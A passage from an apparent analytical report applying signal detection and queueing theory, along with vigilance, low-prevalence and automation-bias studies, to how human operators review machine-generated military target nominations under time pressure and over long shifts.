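Delays become serious before the load reaches 1, because nominations arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and every review takes s seconds, the average wait at a load of ρ is ρs / [2(1 − ρ)], a standard result from queueing theory. With 45-second reviews, the average wait is 68 seconds at 60 requests an hour and just over seven minutes at 76. At 80 or more, the queue keeps growing. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, Savla and Frazzoli (2009) model an operator whose performance depends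 on how busy they have recently been, and prove that there is a maximum request rate the operator can sustain. They also prove that a system can reach this rate by controlling when the operator starts each task.

Once the load approaches 1, the operator must hurry, let some nominations lapse or approve some unread. Hurrying lowers d′ along the speed–accuracy curve. Approving unread produces the mixture described earlier, which can look like poor discrimination and a lenient standard. If the operator approves a share u of nominations unread and judges the rest normally, the observed rates are:

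H(observed) = u + (1 − u)H and F(observed) = u + (1 − u)F

The next table applies these formulas to a hypothetical operator who always takes 45 seconds to review a nomination and approves every nomination they don't have time to read. For the nominations they read, the operator has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.

| Requests per hour | Approved unread | Observed H | Observed F | Apparent d′ | Apparent c |
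|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 160 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 320 | 75% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.9 | −1.3 |

At 160 requests an hour, the operator appears to have a d′ of 1.2 and a c of −0.8, although the operator still judges the nominations they read as well as before.

The result also depends on what happens to nominations that nobody reads. If the system rejected the unread half at 160 requests an hour, H would be 0.42 and F would be 0.08. The apparent d′ would again be 1.2, but the apparent c would be +0.8. If analysts excluded the unread nominations, they would find a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. The same operator could therefore look reckless, overcautious or unaffected by the load.

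When time is short, an operator can make more correct decisions by skipping some tasks. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) studies how to divide time between tasks when accuracy stays low at first and then rises steeply. In one example, the operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the chance of a correct decision after t seconds is 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)). The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives an expected 3.7 correct decisions. Spending three seconds on each of the ten would give only 1.2. If accuracy instead rose fastest at the start and then levelled off, equal time for every task would be best.

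They also considered tasks that lose value while they wait. As tasks lose value faster or arrive more often, the recommended time per task shrinks to a critical value and then drops suddenly to zero. In their simulation of a continuing queue, the total benefit was highest when only one task was expected in the queue at a time. Their later paper, *Attention allocation for decision making queues* (2014), studies the same problem with a deadline for each task and a penalty for late processing.

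The argument for dropping tasks applies to targeting only if dropped nominations stay unapproved. The 2010 model rewards correct decisions and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so dropping a task lowers the score no more than getting it wrong. The earlier speed–accuracy example, which does penalize wrong approvals, gives a similar result for targeting. Suppose 360 nominations arrive in an hour. An operator who spent ten seconds on each and applied the best criterion would approve about one valid target. An operator who picked 104 at random, spent 35 seconds on each and left the other 256 unapproved would approve 50 valid targets and, on average, 0.3 invalid ones. Approving those 256 without review would add about 26 invalid targets.

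### X-ray screening with a five-second limit

Airport screening is one of the few tasks where researchers have measured how time pressure affects both sensitivity and criterion with an automated aid present. The time limits they set are realistic for the job, since screeners spend an average of three to five seconds on an image when many passengers are passing through, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*.

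In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had ten seconds for each image and the other had five. Participants uncovered small parts of the image with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched. Everyone judged 240 images, half of which contained a weapon. For half of the images, they also saw the output of an aid that was right 85% of the time.

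Sensitivity, measured as dₐ (similar to d′, but allowing the two distributions to have different spreads), fell from 2.81 with ten seconds to 1.96 with five. The criterion for reporting a weapon rose from −0.24 to −0.05, so the hurried group needed more evidence before reporting one. If each group's averages described a single operator whose two distributions had equal spreads, the miss rate would rise from about 5% to 15%. The loss of sensitivity alone would raise it to 11%, and the shift in criterion accounts for the rest.

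Two details of the study make the shift in criterion harder to interpret. Rieger and colleagues counted a failure to answer in time as a report of no weapon, which would push the measured criterion in the direction they found. They also excluded three participants, all from the five-second group of originally 24 people, who in the second half of the experiment had either stopped responding or made decisions without uncovering any of the image. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of visual search, but they are the people an auditor looking for approval by default would most want to find.

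Participants who had not found a weapon when time ran short tended to clear the bag. By analogy, time pressure could either lower or raise the criterion, c, for target approval. If operators search a nomination for a reason to reject it, such as a child nearby, they would approve when they had not found one in time, and c would fall. Operators who search for proof that the object is a launcher would instead reject when they had not found it, and c would rise. The review instructions may therefore determine the direction of the shift.

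Time pressure did not increase dependence on the aid. The time limit's effects on sensitivity and criterion did not differ significantly between images with and without the aid, and overall accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86%) than without it (88%). The aid's sensitivity was 2.59, lower than the ten-second group's, so participants had little reason to follow it closely. Rieger and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Rice and others in which people did depend more on an aid under time pressure. They suggest the results differed because the earlier experiments had much tighter time limits, and because their own aid was only moderately reliable and their task fairly easy.

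### Shooting decisions with a deadline

In shoot/don't-shoot experiments, participants see a person holding either a gun or a harmless object and press a key to shoot or not. Most of this research concerns racial bias in policing. It applies the drift diffusion model to a decision with errors similar to those in target approval, but without a machine recommendation.

Pleskac and colleagues (2018), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, model the decision as a running total of evidence that may start with a bias and moves towards a "shoot" or a "don't shoot" boundary. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, which reanalyses their data, reports that participants in the first study missed the 850-millisecond deadline on 3% of trials. It also reports that participants in such studies typically shoot armed Black targets more quickly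 and accurately than armed White ones, but are slower and less accurate in deciding not to shoot unarmed Black targets than unarmed White ones.

More hits and more false alarms together mean a lower criterion for Black targets. The drift diffusion model can explain this in two ways. Participants may start closer to the decision to shoot when they see a Black person, or they may interpret the object as more like a gun. The reanalysis allows the starting point to differ by race but not by object, which makes sense because participants cannot know what the person is holding before they look. Likewise, a targeting operator's starting point could depend on the type of target or the software's confidence score, but not on whether the nomination is valid.

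These racial differences show that a measured change in c can come from how people interpret evidence as well as from a prior leaning. They do not show what a shorter deadline does, because everyone in the first study had the same one. Tighter deadlines would create more missing answers, which an analyst can either discard or keep in the model as decisions that would have taken longer than the limit. The choice should matter little when 3% of answers are missing, but the two methods could give very different results for an approval queue in which many nominations expire.

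### Reliance on AI advice under time pressure

Experiments with AI advice address the main worry about fast approval more directly, but most measure how often people follow the advice and do not report d′ or c. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. For each puzzle, the simulated AI had a 60% chance of recommending the best medicine, a 20% chance of recommending a correct but inferior one and a 20% chance of recommending a wrong one. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

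In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, which was not a significant difference. Participants stayed fast after the timers were removed, which made the comparison less clear. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked either entirely with timers or entirely without them. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 0.41 without timers and 0.59 with them, while the average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41.

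In target approval, overreliance would roughly correspond to F, the share of bad recommendations that the person accepts. A rise in F could reflect lower sensitivity, a lower criterion or both. Suppose participants also followed 90% of the best recommendations in both groups, a figure invented for illustration. Then, under time pressure, d′ would fall from 1.5 to 1.1 and c from −0.5 to −0.8. If they instead followed 96% of the best recommendations under time pressure, d′ would be unchanged and the rise in F would come entirely from a lower c.

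Participants who saw the advice with the puzzle lost little accuracy when timers were added, scoring 0.77 without them and 0.74 with them, while those with no advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Following an adviser that scored 0.70 on average was a reasonable way to cope with limited time, even though it meant accepting more of its mistakes.

The effect of a timer also depended on when people saw the AI's advice. Among people who had to give their own answer first, overreliance rose less, from 0.36 without a timer to 0.44 with one. Among people who got a random mix of early advice, late advice and none, it was lower with a timer (0.44) than without (0.50). Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and others on advice that arrives after a first answer. Giving people less time to study the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider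 their first answer usually reduced it. The early-advice condition, which had the largest increase in overreliance, is the closest match to targeting, because an operator sees the nomination before forming a judgement.

Experts may react differently from online volunteers. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

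Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in DNA testing, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make this kind of error more frequent. But the counts are small and, if treated as independent, are compatible with time pressure having anywhere from halved to almost doubled the error rate. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks sometimes give a different answer.

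Time pressure made the experts move further towards the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55. In the 38 cases of automation bias, the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference because the cases were so few.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the same team reanalyses the experiment with a statistical model that estimates how much weight the final answers gave to the AI and to the experts' own first estimates. The two had nearly equal influence. The AI's weight grew under time pressure, but the experts' own estimates still counted for slightly more. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The paper adds detail to the 2024 result but, because it uses the same data, is not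 an independent replication.

Giving the AI more weight can be reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight, and that people typically give it about 30%. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Because the advice reduced error more with the countdown, the experts had good reason to rely on it more when they had less time.

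*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same task with 28 experts to study a different bias, the tendency to accept advice because it agrees with one's own mistaken estimate. Time pressure again increased reliance on the AI but weakened this tendency. Hurried experts apparently followed the advice more whether or not it matched their own estimate. The pathology results do not separate sensitivity from criterion, because the experts estimated percentages and the researchers measured how far those estimates moved.

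The form of the time limit may explain part of the difference between these studies. The pathologists had a separate countdown for each image, so a quick answer gave them no extra time for the next one. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that real deadlines come from the volume of specimens. Swaroop's participants had a fixed period to treat as many aliens as possible, so copying the AI left them more time for other puzzles. A targeting operator with a growing queue is in a similar position, because approving one nomination without much thought leaves more time for the rest.

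## How frequent requests and rare errors affect attention over a shift

An operator who reviews 60 nominations an hour for eight hours makes 480 decisions. If nine in ten nominations are valid, only 48 of those decisions should be rejections. Psychologists have found two effects that could matter here. People watching for rare events detect fewer of them as the watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), and they miss a larger share of them when the events are rarer (the prevalence effect).

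Most of this research treats the rare event, here the invalid nomination, as the signal. A miss in these studies therefore corresponds to a wrongful approval, and a more conservative watcher corresponds to an operator with a lower c.

### Detection over a long watch

Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of vigilance in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed more and more signals over long watches. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews his work and later research. Mackworth's participants watched a clock hand for up to two hours and reported its occasional double steps. Their detection rate clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If approval works the same way, an order to stay alert late in a shift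 would achieve little.

Researchers first described the decrement only as a falling detection rate, which in approval terms is a rising wrongful approval rate (F). Two papers in 1963 applied signal detection theory and disagreed about whether sensitivity fell. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people kept their sensitivity but became more conservative about reporting signals. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. But the detection rate in Broadbent and Gregory's study did not decline, so there was no decrement to explain.

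John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further studies in 1977. Observers in these studies consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Statistically significant losses of sensitivity were about 20%. For an operator with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, a 20% loss of sensitivity would raise F from 0.16 to 0.21. If d′ stayed at 2 and c fell to −0.5, F would rise to 0.31.

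### Event rate and memory load

The event rate is the number of events per minute that a watcher must check, most of which are harmless. In 1964 Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett showed that people detected far fewer signals when the harmless events came faster, even though the number of signals per hour stayed the same. They thought of watching as a series of decisions about whether to attend to the display, and a faster stream requires more of these decisions for each signal. But adding harmless events also makes signals a smaller share of the stream, so this design doesn't separate the effect of event rate from the effect of rarity.

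In an experiment published in 1979, Raja Parasuraman separated the effect of frequent events from that of rare targets. Participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Roughly one sound in 15 was a target at both rates, which would correspond to a prior validity of 0.93. Some participants did what Parasuraman called a simultaneous task, in which the target was a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others did what he called a successive task, in which every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so they had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

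Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which indicates a more conservative criterion. Sensitivity declined only in the successive task at the fast rate. Parasuraman found that sensitivity declined under the same combination when he classified earlier studies, although some studies with a fast successive task had found no loss.

An operator who checks each image against a memory of what a launcher looks like is doing something close to a successive task. A reference picture beside the image would make the task more like a simultaneous one. By this analogy, a faster queue would harm discrimination more for an operator working from memory than for one with a reference picture.

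See and colleagues (1995) found a less regular pattern in a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 conditions. They divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of a watch by a measure of its random variation, so their effect sizes are not changes in d′. The average effect size was 0.71. The table gives the averages by type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. "Cognitive" stimuli are letters, digits or other symbols, and "sensory" stimuli differ in a physical property such as brightness.

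| Task | Stimuli | Low event rate | High event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous | Cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive | Cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Sensitivity declined in most kinds of task, including simultaneous ones. A faster stream made the decline much worse in successive sensory tasks and apparently in simultaneous cognitive ones, but not in the other two kinds. The overall average, weighted by number of conditions, is 0.55 at low event rates and 0.66 at high ones, a modest difference. It is uncertain which row best describes approving targets from imagery.

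A larger obstacle to applying the event-rate effect is that Parasuraman's analysis, as Swets noted, confined the loss of sensitivity to events 2.5 seconds or less apart, or at least 1,440 an hour. Even the military aspiration of a thousand decisions an hour is only slightly above the 900 events an hour in Parasuraman's slow condition. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect sensitivity to decline faster over a shift at 180 nominations an hour than at 60. Having less time for each review is a more likely cause of lost sensitivity at such rates, and it would apply from the first hour.

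### When invalid nominations are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In a targeting queue, the equivalent would be F rising from 0.07 to 0.30 as prior validity rose from 0.5 to 0.99. Training does not appear to remove the effect, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

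Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. People were much more conservative when targets were rare. Criterion differed by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The criterion shift increased with the gap in prevalence, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

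The 1.80 is a standardised difference, so an analyst should not subtract it from an operator's c. It may also be too large. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects. Still, almost any plausible correction would leave a substantial shift. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets on 2% to 5% of trials, which corresponds to a prior validity of 0.95 to 0.98. There is less evidence for queues in which 10% or more of the nominations are invalid.

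In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that rarity changes both how much evidence a person needs before deciding they have found what they are looking for and how long they will search before answering "absent". An operator looking for a disqualifying detail, such as a red cross on a roof, might therefore demand a clearer cross or stop looking sooner. Either change would raise F, but only stopping sooner would shorten reviews.

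Researchers disagree about how much early stopping contributes to the low prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early stopping as an explanation for searches of moving displays. Habit may also play a part, because someone who has pressed the same key many times can press it again before finishing the search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that habit explains the effect in some circumstances.

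The features people look for can also change. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, inserted extra trials with known targets and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. The extra trials reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target they contained. Eye tracking showed that they drew attention to that target's features without changing the criterion or the number of items inspected. An operator who has recently seen several civilian lorries among the nominations might similarly become better at spotting lorries but not ambulances.

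### Feedback and expectations

The prevalence effect depends strongly on whether people learn the result of each decision. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was nearly one standard deviation larger in studies with feedback after every trial than in studies with none. When targets are rare, people who get feedback mostly learn that no target was present, which strengthens their expectation of finding none next time.

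The shift can reverse when people get no feedback. David Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time into categories, then made one category rarer. People widened that category to include items they had previously left out. An operator who did the same would start rejecting doubtful but valid nominations as the software made fewer errors. Later experiments on road hazards and cancer cells did not find a reliable reversal, although withholding feedback removed the usual shift.

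Targeting operators probably receive less feedback than participants in most laboratory studies, because somebody has to establish what was hit and report it back. The laboratory results may therefore overstate the effect in a targeting unit. But if operators regularly heard about destroyed launchers and seldom about strikes on the wrong lorry, they would come to expect even fewer invalid nominations than there were.

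Expectations may also explain why the criterion moves during a watch. Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that participants begin by expecting too many signals, then gradually reduce their reports to match the true rate. In *The Watching*, a short review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) notes that training often causes this false expectation, because instructors show trainees many signals in a short time. If half the nominations in an operator's training set were invalid, the operator's c could fall in the first weeks of real work simply because they learned the true proportion.

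Gawron also describes a "vicious circle" hypothesis, in which people judge how common signals are by how often they report one. Someone who misses a few signals concludes that signals are rare, becomes more conservative and misses more. Under this hypothesis, an operator approving targets would treat each wrongful approval they didn't notice as further evidence that the software was reliable.

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. An operator has a d′ of 2, counts both errors as equally serious and correctly believes that 10% of nominations are invalid. With the best criterion for those values, the operator rejects 6% of nominations. If the operator then takes 6% as the share of invalid nominations and adjusts the criterion to match, F rises from 0.54 to 0.64. Two more rounds of the same adjustment raise it to 0.75.

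The same process can lead an operator to reject more nominations. If the payoff ratio were 9, the operator would begin by rejecting 23% of nominations, conclude that the software was worse than it is and become stricter. The hypothesis is plausible for targeting because operators who never learn the outcomes have little except their own decisions to go on, but it does not establish that operators generally drift towards approval.

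### Whether more accurate software makes errors harder to catch

If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, improving the software could make its remaining errors harder to catch. Some of that change would be sensible, since a higher prior probability that a nomination is valid justifies a lower criterion for approving it. But operators might catch so few of the remaining errors that their review protects almost nobody.

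Trust can reduce checking, as research on coding assistants shows. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, or visibly failed those checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

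This comparison is about how noticeable an error is and does not show what happens when errors become rarer. It is still relevant to targeting because an invalid nomination looks like any other item in the queue, and no failed test draws attention to it. Seeded nominations would measure the operator's performance better than the operator's own confidence would.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, varied the error rate of a simulated model. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 120 images, and the model drew a box around the shape it identified as a T. Depending on the group, the model was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of images. Participants had to answer "present" or "absent" for every image and received no feedback. The proportion of boxes that marked a real T, the closest equivalent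 of prior validity, was 44% for the worst model and 94% for the best.

When the model boxed the wrong shape and there was no T in the image, participants only had to inspect the box to notice the mistake. Those with the least accurate models almost always noticed it. Those with the 95% model accepted significantly more of these boxes than those with the 50% model, even though the boxes were no harder to judge, which suggests that some people stopped checking.

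But the evidence for this decline is weak. Each person with the 95% model saw only two such images, so the group of about 35 people made roughly 70 such decisions. In a second experiment, with 587 people and models that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, participants again noticed fewer false boxes as accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant. Most people caught most or all of the false boxes, and a minority agreed with the model without checking carefully.

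Overall accuracy nevertheless rose with the accuracy of the model. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reaches a similar result by simulation, using data on how much people rely on AI. Raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90% increased predicted reliance by about eight percentage points, but predicted error rates fell from 21–41% to 5–9%. No nurses made decisions in the simulation, so it shows only what the assumed pattern of reliance implies.

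Better software usually reduces the total harm, even if operators approve a larger share of invalid nominations. The expected number of wrongful approvals is N(1 − p)F, where N is the number of nominations, p is the share that are valid, and F is the probability that an operator approves an invalid one. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.98, invalid nominations per thousand fall from 100 to 20, so F would have to rise more than fivefold for the total to increase. An operator with an F of 0.16 would have to approve more than 80% of invalid nominations. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate more than quadrupled, but misses per thousand images fell from 35 to 3.

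Higher volume can cancel this gain. At Wolfe's miss rates, a unit that responded to the better software by processing 12 times as many nominations would have slightly more wrongful approvals than before. Even when the total falls, reviewers are less likely to save each person whom the software wrongly nominates. A unit should therefore report both the number of wrongful approvals and F.

### Lost sensitivity, a shifted criterion or lapses

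Detection rates may fall during a watch for at least three reasons. People may discriminate less well, demand more evidence before reporting a signal, or sometimes fail to attend at all. Klein and Feltmate point out that lapses in attention reduce both hits and false alarms because people don't respond during them. An analyst who calculates only d′ and c will therefore see what looks like lower sensitivity and a more conservative criterion. Approvals given without reading the request create a similar problem.

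In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) also explain why a more conservative criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. It should reduce both hits and false alarms, but watchers in most vigilance experiments already make very few false alarms. Because that number cannot fall below zero, only hits decline.

Operators with a high correct approval rate (H) create the same problem for an auditor. Suppose a hypothetical operator keeps a d′ of 3 throughout a shift while c falls from −1.3 to −1.8, so that F rises from 0.42 to 0.62. This operator wrongly rejects fewer than one valid nomination in 100, so an auditor who scores 100 valid nominations from each half of the shift will probably find no wrongful rejections in either. A common correction treats zero errors as half an error, which gives H = 0.995 for both halves. The auditor would then calculate that d′ fell from 2.8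 to 2.3 and c moved only from −1.2 to −1.4.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this effect accounts for much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. Their participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's non-targets were all everyday objects. The other group also saw occasional animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and produced more false alarms. When they analysed all responses together, both sensitivity and willingness to respond seemed to fall. When they compared only the targets with the similar animals, willingness to respond still fell but sensitivity did not.

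Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the earlier literature. Parasuraman, for example, collected confidence ratings on every sound and still found a loss of sensitivity in one condition. The animal experiment shows that an analyst can mistake a shift in criterion for lost sensitivity, but not that this explains every reported loss.

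In 1998, Balakrishnan challenged the view that people adopt a conservative criterion when signals are rare. Nearly all the evidence for this view came from the bias measure β, which depends on the technical assumptions of signal detection theory. An analysis without those assumptions suggested that people were not biased towards either response, even when signals were rare and the watch was long. To reconcile this with the usual results, Balakrishnan considered whether rarity might change how widely the evidence varies or the rule people use to stop gathering it. If the stopping rule changes in an approval queue, a fall in the measured criterion c could reflect shorter searches by operators who still apply the same standard to what they find.

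To separate the three explanations, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and fitted a curve to the share of signals that people reported at each strength, early and late in the watch. When people miss even the strongest signals, the cause is probably a lapse of attention, because an attentive person would have seen them even with poor discrimination or a somewhat stricter criterion. McCarley and Yamani found strong evidence that sensitivity fell, people became more conservative and lapses increased over the watch.

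The table applies this logic to an invented operator who starts a shift with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Each later row changes one thing. "Obvious" invalid nominations are twice as far from valid ones on the evidence scale as ordinary invalid nominations are.

| Late in the shift | Valid approved | Ordinary invalid approved | Obvious invalid approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
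| Sensitivity falls by 20% | 79% | 21% | 0.8% |
| Criterion falls to −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 0.6% |
| One nomination in five approved without looking | 87% | 33% | 20% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart using only ordinary nominations. Obvious errors distinguish the two, because an operator who has only become more lenient still rejects nearly all such errors. Approval of a clearly marked ambulance is therefore stronger evidence of a lapse than approval of a doubtful lorry.

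The choice of measure also affects whether sensitivity appears to fall. Klein and Feltmate review simulations in which A′, an alternative to d′, falls when only the criterion moves away from neutral. When researchers applied McCarley and Yamani's method to a large data set that had shown a significant fall in A′, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses are artefacts but that rejecting all of them would go too far. A shift in criterion has the most consistent support across this research, and lapses deserve more attention than most older studies gave them.

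### From watching to approving

A watcher in a typical vigilance experiment looks for a faint, brief signal and does nothing when there is none, so a lapse in attention counts as "no signal". An approver has to answer every request, and one who stops paying attention may stop the queue or click carelessly.

Requiring an answer to every item does not prevent the decrement. Parasuraman's participants rated every sound, and their detection rates still fell. In a 1965 experiment by Broadbent and Gregory, people judged a light every 3.5 seconds and said whether they were sure. Their sensitivity did not decline, but they became more reluctant to report doubtful signals. An approver who changed in the same way would let more doubtful nominations through but still reject the clear errors.

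Some modern tasks more closely resemble a run of approvals. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing for the 3 resembles approving an invalid nomination out of habit. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that the task also depends on people's ability to stop a movement they have already begun. A person might recognise the 3 and press anyway. An operator who clicked "approve" nine times in ten might do the same at high speed, though one with 20 seconds for each decision would have much more time to stop.

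In another test, the ANTI-Vea, people report which way an arrow points on most trials but must press a different key when the arrow is slightly out of place. This is probably the closest of these tasks to approval, since the rare case requires a different response rather than no response. Over time, people reported fewer of the displaced arrows and made fewer false reports. In Feltmate and Klein's own version, sensitivity fell slightly, with A′ dropping from 0.905 to 0.886, and the criterion became more conservative. A′ can change when the criterion shifts, so even that small loss of sensitivity is uncertain.

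Detection over a shift may depend more on whether the evidence stays on the screen than on whether the operator must respond. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible until someone notices them. A nomination usually stays on the screen until the operator decides, so a tired operator can look again. This is a good reason to expect less decline than in Mackworth's experiment, particularly when operators have several minutes for each review. The advantage would shrink if nominations expired quickly or the operator had to judge a moving vehicle on live video.

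Operators who control several uncrewed aircraft have to fit approvals around other work, such as changing routes and answering messages. Extra activity does not necessarily keep people alert. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a clock-like device for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the light more slowly. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

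Theories of vigilance differ on how supervising more aircraft should affect attention. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes resource-depletion theories, which hold that sustained tasks are demanding and use up people's capacity to attend. On that view, each additional aircraft should worsen the decline in attention. Gawron describes an older theory that attributes the decline to falling arousal, and cites evidence that stimulants and loud noise reduce it. If that theory is right, moderate extra work could help an operator with a slow queue, but not one who already had too little time.

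Invalid nominations can also take attention away from the aircraft. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment by Dixon and others in which people did a tracking task while an automated system helped them monitor equipment. They performed worse when the system often raised false alarms than when it often missed faults, because they had to stop and evaluate every alarm. An operator who received many invalid nominations would face the same interruptions, and a test that scored only the approvals would not measure the effect on the operator's other work.

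## Experiments on whether people approve machine recommendations by default

Participants in most vigilance experiments decide for themselves whether a signal is present, but a targeting operator starts from a machine's recommendation. The operator may follow the recommendation when the available evidence shows that it is wrong, which is called automation bias and raises the wrongful approval rate (F). The operator may also reject a recommendation that is right, which is called algorithm aversion and lowers the correct approval rate (H).

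The same operator can both approve invalid nominations and reject valid ones. With a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, an operator approves 31% of invalid nominations and rejects 31% of valid ones. If c falls to −0.5, the operator approves 50% of invalid nominations and rejects 16% of valid ones. An experiment that reports only one kind of error therefore cannot show whether people lean towards approval. Algorithm aversion is not always the safer mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew rejected that output before shooting it down.

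Recent experiments have produced mixed results on whether people approve machine recommendations by default. In one, recommendations made members of the public more willing to give approval. Three others, with soldiers or officer cadets, found either the opposite or no clear effect.

### Recommendations that lower the criterion

Benk and Miller provide the most direct evidence for a drift towards approval, because they measured d′ and c separately. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words that included misleading cues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes/no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation, and the third also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received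 no recommendation.

The baseline c was 1.16, a strong lean towards saying that the theme was absent. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 on their own, 0.21 with the exploration tool and 0.34 with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change c. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. If d′ were 1, a value chosen for illustration, a fall in c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate H from 0.25 to 0.37 and nearly double the rate of wrongful approvals F, from 0.05 to 0.09.

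Even so, these participants were far from approving by default, since a c of 0.82 still means saying no to most puzzles. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both errors counted equally, the best c would be 0, and the recommendations moved people closer to it. In the invented example, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it does harm depends on the payoff ratio.

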